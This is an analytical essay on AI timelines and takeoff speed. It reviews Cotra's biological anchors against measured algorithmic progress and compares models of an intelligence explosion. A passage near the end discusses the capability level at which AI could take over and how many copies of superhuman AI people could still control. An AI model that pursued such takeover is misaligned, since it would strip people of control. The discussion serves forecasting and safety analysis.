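Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the source of widely used figures for the brain and evolution, is now old enough to check. It forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra made six guesses about how much computation this would take with the algorithms of 2020. She called them biological anchors, and for each one she also assumed a limit on how far better algorithms could reduce the requirement. The medians and weights below are from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022):

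| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Room for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 OOMs |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% | 2 OOMs |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 3 OOMs |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 OOMs |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 5 OOMs |

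The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six estimates were too low. Combining these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2052.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges Cotra's date to be about 20 years too late, but this is based on what forecasters now expect, so the date may still turn out to be right. Her inputs can already be compared with measurements. Alexander finds that she was close on spending and chip prices, and badly wrong on algorithms. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured an improvement of 200%, or threefold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150, or 2.2 OOMs.

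Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's AlexNet study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because a narrow benchmark is easier to optimise for than general ability. Using the study's rate would have removed only 0.7 of the 2.2 OOMs. The rest came from relying on that study, because AlexNet's performance was an easy target and efficiency has improved faster on harder ones. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

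*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of a later model by Davidson, suggests that the compute requirement mattered at least as much as the growth in effective compute. Raising the assumed growth from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP instead moved it to 2032, and making both changes moved it to late 2028. The lower requirement depends on a rough judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In March 2026, Anthropic still estimated that AI completed 1% of the company's research with only high-level supervision, although that measures the work AI did and not what it could have done.

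The anchors are still in dispute. Alexander argues that the extreme ones cancel out, and the arithmetic supports this. On a logarithmic scale, the weighted average of the six is about 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP, only a little over twice the figure for a brain-sized network with medium tasks. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors. A figure based on nematode nervous systems may have nothing to do with how much computation AI needs, in which case it would cancel another bad figure only by luck.

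Cotra's more recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours. Forecasters who use newer methods have also revised their dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

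Cotra's forecast caps how much algorithms can improve by 2100, and these caps are the closest it comes to estimating the software ceiling. Training efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, or 2.9 orders of magnitude in total. That already exceeds the cap for two of her six anchors and nearly reaches it for two more. An estimate of the ceiling that is too low can be ruled out within a few years, but we can't tell that one is too high until improvement stops.

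## What an estimate must show to bear on takeoff speed

A distant ceiling allows a fast takeoff but doesn't cause one. Forethought gives a figure of about 12 orders of magnitude for software, but warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit. A near ceiling is more informative because it limits AI's total gains, however quickly AI improves.

Davidson's simulation shows how much the distance to the ceiling matters. He reran it with a higher ceiling, which widened the range of total distances from 6–16 OOMs to 6–22. Forethought counts one OOM as roughly a year of progress at the recent pace, so three years of progress fit under every ceiling in both ranges, which is why the chance of making them within one year barely changed. Ten years of progress need about 10 OOMs. If every distance is equally likely, the chance of having that much room is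 60% in the original range and 75% in the wider one. This helps explain why the simulated chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%.

So even with the higher ceiling, only about a third of the runs that had room for ten years of progress achieved it within a year. To predict which runs the real world will resemble, forecasters need to know how fast AI improves just above human level, how much each OOM adds to its abilities, and how much compute companies have by then. They also need to specify what level of capability matters, which may be far below the ceiling.

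### Progress just above human level

The same increase in effective compute can take very different amounts of time. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His best guess was that this requires 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. In his model, that increase takes about 12 years if people do all the research, and about 5 if AI takes over research tasks as it becomes able to do them.

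*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the same point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k = 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. For AI, k stands for the return on each round of self-improvement, and the delay stands for the time each round takes.

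Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short. His main evidence is that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have required exponentially more effort. If steady natural selection produced steady gains, a mind that improves its own designer should improve at an increasing rate. He also sees no reason for improvement to suddenly become much harder just above human level.

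The fossil record stops at human level, so it can't show how hard the next steps are. Yudkowsky himself notes that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns. He also argues that human minds are badly designed, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That is a reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond human level, but it is little evidence of how fast AI would get there.

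Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed with a formula, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines in detail:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose AI does the research, so optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stayed constant, intelligence would grow exponentially. Bostrom considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so the rate of improvement is proportional to I². Intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He supports this case with Moore's law, assuming that computers kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort.

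Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This correction matters less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about 3 million-fold over that period, so recalcitrance still fell roughly as I^(−0.8). The rate of improvement would then be proportional to I^1.8, and intelligence in the model would become infinite after 22 or 23 months instead of 18.

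Thorstad's stronger objection is that chip capacity isn't intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine tenths of a task becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the task gets only ten times faster.

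He also warns against extending a curve just because it has fitted so far. A well-known model from 1960 fitted past world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Toby Ord accepts that any such curve must eventually fail. But if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, the curve could describe most of the growth correctly before it fails.

Measured trends are a better guide than these analogies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into tasks and distinguishes AI's capability, the share of those tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, research eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. With Tadepalli's central settings, even unlimited compute could raise research output only sixfold if AI can do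 half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more tasks. If that compute could do only as much work as the human staff, automating every task would at most double research output.

For progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people, the returns to research must be above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), mostly from METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both intervals include values below 1, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent an explosion in the simulations that produce one.

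Some direct evidence also suggests that AI is getting better at research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Nobody knows how much that improvement in decisions would speed up research.

### What each order of magnitude buys

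Ryan Greenblatt gives the most concrete answer in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He guesses that each OOM of effective compute could buy three times as many copies of an AI system, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) on the scale of human professionals. Someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession. His median forecast for the first year after full automation is a millionfold gain, or 6 OOMs:

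| | At full automation | After 6 more OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50× | 200× |
| Ability in AI research | About the 10th-best human | About 6 SDs above the best human |

In total, these copies would do as much work as 4 billion people, each of them far better at research than any human.

The figure of 1.2 SDs comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 used perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, and its lead ranged from 0.5 SDs on the SAT, an American college admissions test, to 1.4 SDs on the verbal part of the GRE, the equivalent for graduate school. Greenblatt gets larger gains from other evidence, with 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from the Go program AlphaGo Zero and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ.

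All of this evidence has to be extrapolated far beyond the human range, where the choice of scale makes an enormous difference. Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank, with each OOM improving an AI system's rank in its profession 20-fold. After 6 OOMs, an AI system in a typical research field would match the best person from about a million Earths. On the SD scale, the same 6 OOMs would put it about 11 SDs above the median. In a field of 2 million people per Earth, only one person in about 3 × 10²¹ Earths would be that good. Greenblatt prefers the SD scale but thinks real human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SDs.

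Forethought took from Greenblatt a lead of three times the gap between the top human expert and a median one, but Greenblatt's published numbers support a smaller lead. A lead of 6 standard deviations is 1.2 times the gap between the best and the median person in a field of 2 million, or twice the gap between the best few researchers and the median employee at a leading AI company.

Sceptics argue that ability grows only with the logarithm of computation. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If this holds generally, exponential growth in effective compute improves AI at a steady pace, and progress speeds up only if compute grows faster than exponentially. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version that he doesn't believe, in which millions of copies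 of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one copy.

Greenblatt's estimate is logarithmic too, since it adds the same 1.2 SDs for every tenfold increase in compute. One forecaster who cites logarithmic returns as evidence against an intelligence explosion assumes a larger gain per tenfold increase, about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs of the general population. The two sides disagree more about how much difference an extra SD makes than about the shape of the curve. Greenblatt points out that the best AI researchers achieve far more than the median ones, so returns to ability seem high near the top of the human range, but he accepts that they could fall sharply just beyond it.

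The logarithm applies to the ability of each copy, but the number of copies can grow in direct proportion to efficiency. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in reply to critics such as Thorstad, assumes that research labour grows this way. One reader objected that identical copies staffing a company would share the same blind spots. Davidson's co-author answered that copies can retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less talented ones. Ord calls growth in the number of copies a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

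An exchange rate like this lets us check Davidson's 2023 guess that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. He reasoned that human-level AI would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold, when software was already doubling about once a year. If progress sped up tenfold too, a year would bring ten doublings, or 3 OOMs, which corresponds to 3.6 SDs at Greenblatt's rate.

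But if researchers duplicate one another's work, ten times the effort speeds up research by less than ten times. Under Davidson and Houlden's later assumption about duplication, progress would be four times as fast. Progress over the year would then be 1.2 OOMs, or 1.4 SDs. If software improves threefold a year instead of twofold, these figures rise to 1.9 OOMs and 2.3 SDs. Being 1.4 SDs above the best humans may not be enough for superintelligence, which Davidson defines as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

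### The computation available at the time

The compute a company has when AI takes over its research determines how many AI researchers and experiments it can run. Davidson and Houlden hold this amount fixed, although it has recently grown several-fold a year. Davidson roughly estimates that tripling compute would make the explosion two to three times as fast but wouldn't make it last much longer, because progress still slows once returns fall below 1.

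More AI researchers may help little if they have to wait for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a formula for this case that caps the speed-up at about 30-fold. A software-only takeoff is also less likely if researchers can recognise the best ideas only in large models. Josephson treats this as a key question in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

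*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) turns a shortage of compute into a forecast. AI systems may think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but they acquire deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. The post expects AI to automate this process between 2028 and 2032, just as the growth of the world's computing capacity slows for lack of machines to print chips and skilled people. AI would then have to expand industry before it could learn much faster:

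- 2 to 3 years to make robots useful for most work
- 3 to 5 years to convert existing factories to building them
- about 10 years of annual doublings, for a thousandfold increase in chip production

This puts the end of the process between about 2044 and 2050. Training new models would then take a thousandth of the time, and AI could make the remaining breakthroughs within months.

The post's author calls this an upper bound and gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, since someone could at any time invent a much faster way for AI to learn. One commenter doubted the slowdown, because chipmakers can build more factories and several companies now design competitive chips. The author replied that they all depend on the same scarce chip-printing machines. A weaker part of the argument is the assumption that a thousand times as many chips would make training a thousand times as fast. The steps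 of a training run must happen in sequence, so extra chips shorten it only up to a point. The upper bound is therefore not firm, even if the industrial forecast is right.

### The level that matters

The most demanding accounts of an intelligence explosion require an enormous lead over people. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted by Thorstad, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A much smaller lead could change who controls the world. Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a leading company could build AI capable of taking over before using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. The answer depends on the first few orders of magnitude above human level, which AI could reach long before it approached any ceiling.

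Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of where the level might be. He thinks people might just barely control AI systems 4 SDs above the human range, if they strictly limited the systems' speed and number and did a great deal of checking. He doubts that present methods could control 20 million copies at 6 SDs. In most research fields his AI systems start about 1 SD below the best human, so they would reach 4 SDs after about 4 OOMs and 6 SDs after about 6. Forethought's range for the ceiling starts at 6 OOMs, so on these figures it hardly matters whether the ceiling is 12 OOMs away or 16. The ceiling's distance would matter a great deal if GATE's default of 4 OOMs above the algorithms of early 2025 were right, because AI will have covered some of that distance before it automates research.

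Yudkowsky places the level that matters at the point where AI could build molecular machines, and he considers growth beyond it mostly irrelevant to present policy. He suggested predicting protein structures as one route there. AlphaFold has since learned to do this without giving anyone the power to build such machines, so a single impressive ability is a poor marker of that level.

*Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad thinks speed still makes a large difference. If AI gains power slowly, competitors have time to catch up and governments to respond, so one system is less likely to end up in control.

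### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | Speed above human level | Capability per OOM | Computation available | Level that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software ceilings alone (Forethought's 12 OOMs, GATE's 4) | No | No | No | No |
| Forethought's growth model | Yes, largely by judgement | Taken from Greenblatt | Held fixed | No |
| Tadepalli | Yes, from measured trends | Only as a share of research tasks | Held fixed, without experiments | No |
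| Redwood Research | Assumes 6 OOMs in the first year | Yes, mainly from exams | Assumes 20,000 copies | Partly, through control |
| Davidson, on superintelligence within a year | From a tenfold rise in effort | No | Not specified | Defined loosely |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Assumes no breakthrough | No | Yes, with an industrial forecast | No |

Greenblatt's estimate is the broadest, but he assumes its starting speed. Although Tadepalli's estimate does the most to measure speed, it can't be used to determine how capable the resulting AI would be.

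Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think that experiments would now do more than further modelling to settle how fast takeoff would be. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, because an explosion would be less likely if most of it did. That result would need careful interpretation, since AI could also write, filter and check data. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Very few organisations could run this last test at the largest scale, because it would take as much compute as a leading company's biggest training run.

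One round of such experiments would not settle whether progress can keep accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, recommends following several generations of AI systems and recording how much each one gains, how long it takes, what resources it uses and whether its gains carry over to other fields. A larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

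Tadepalli's simulations suggest starting with how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.
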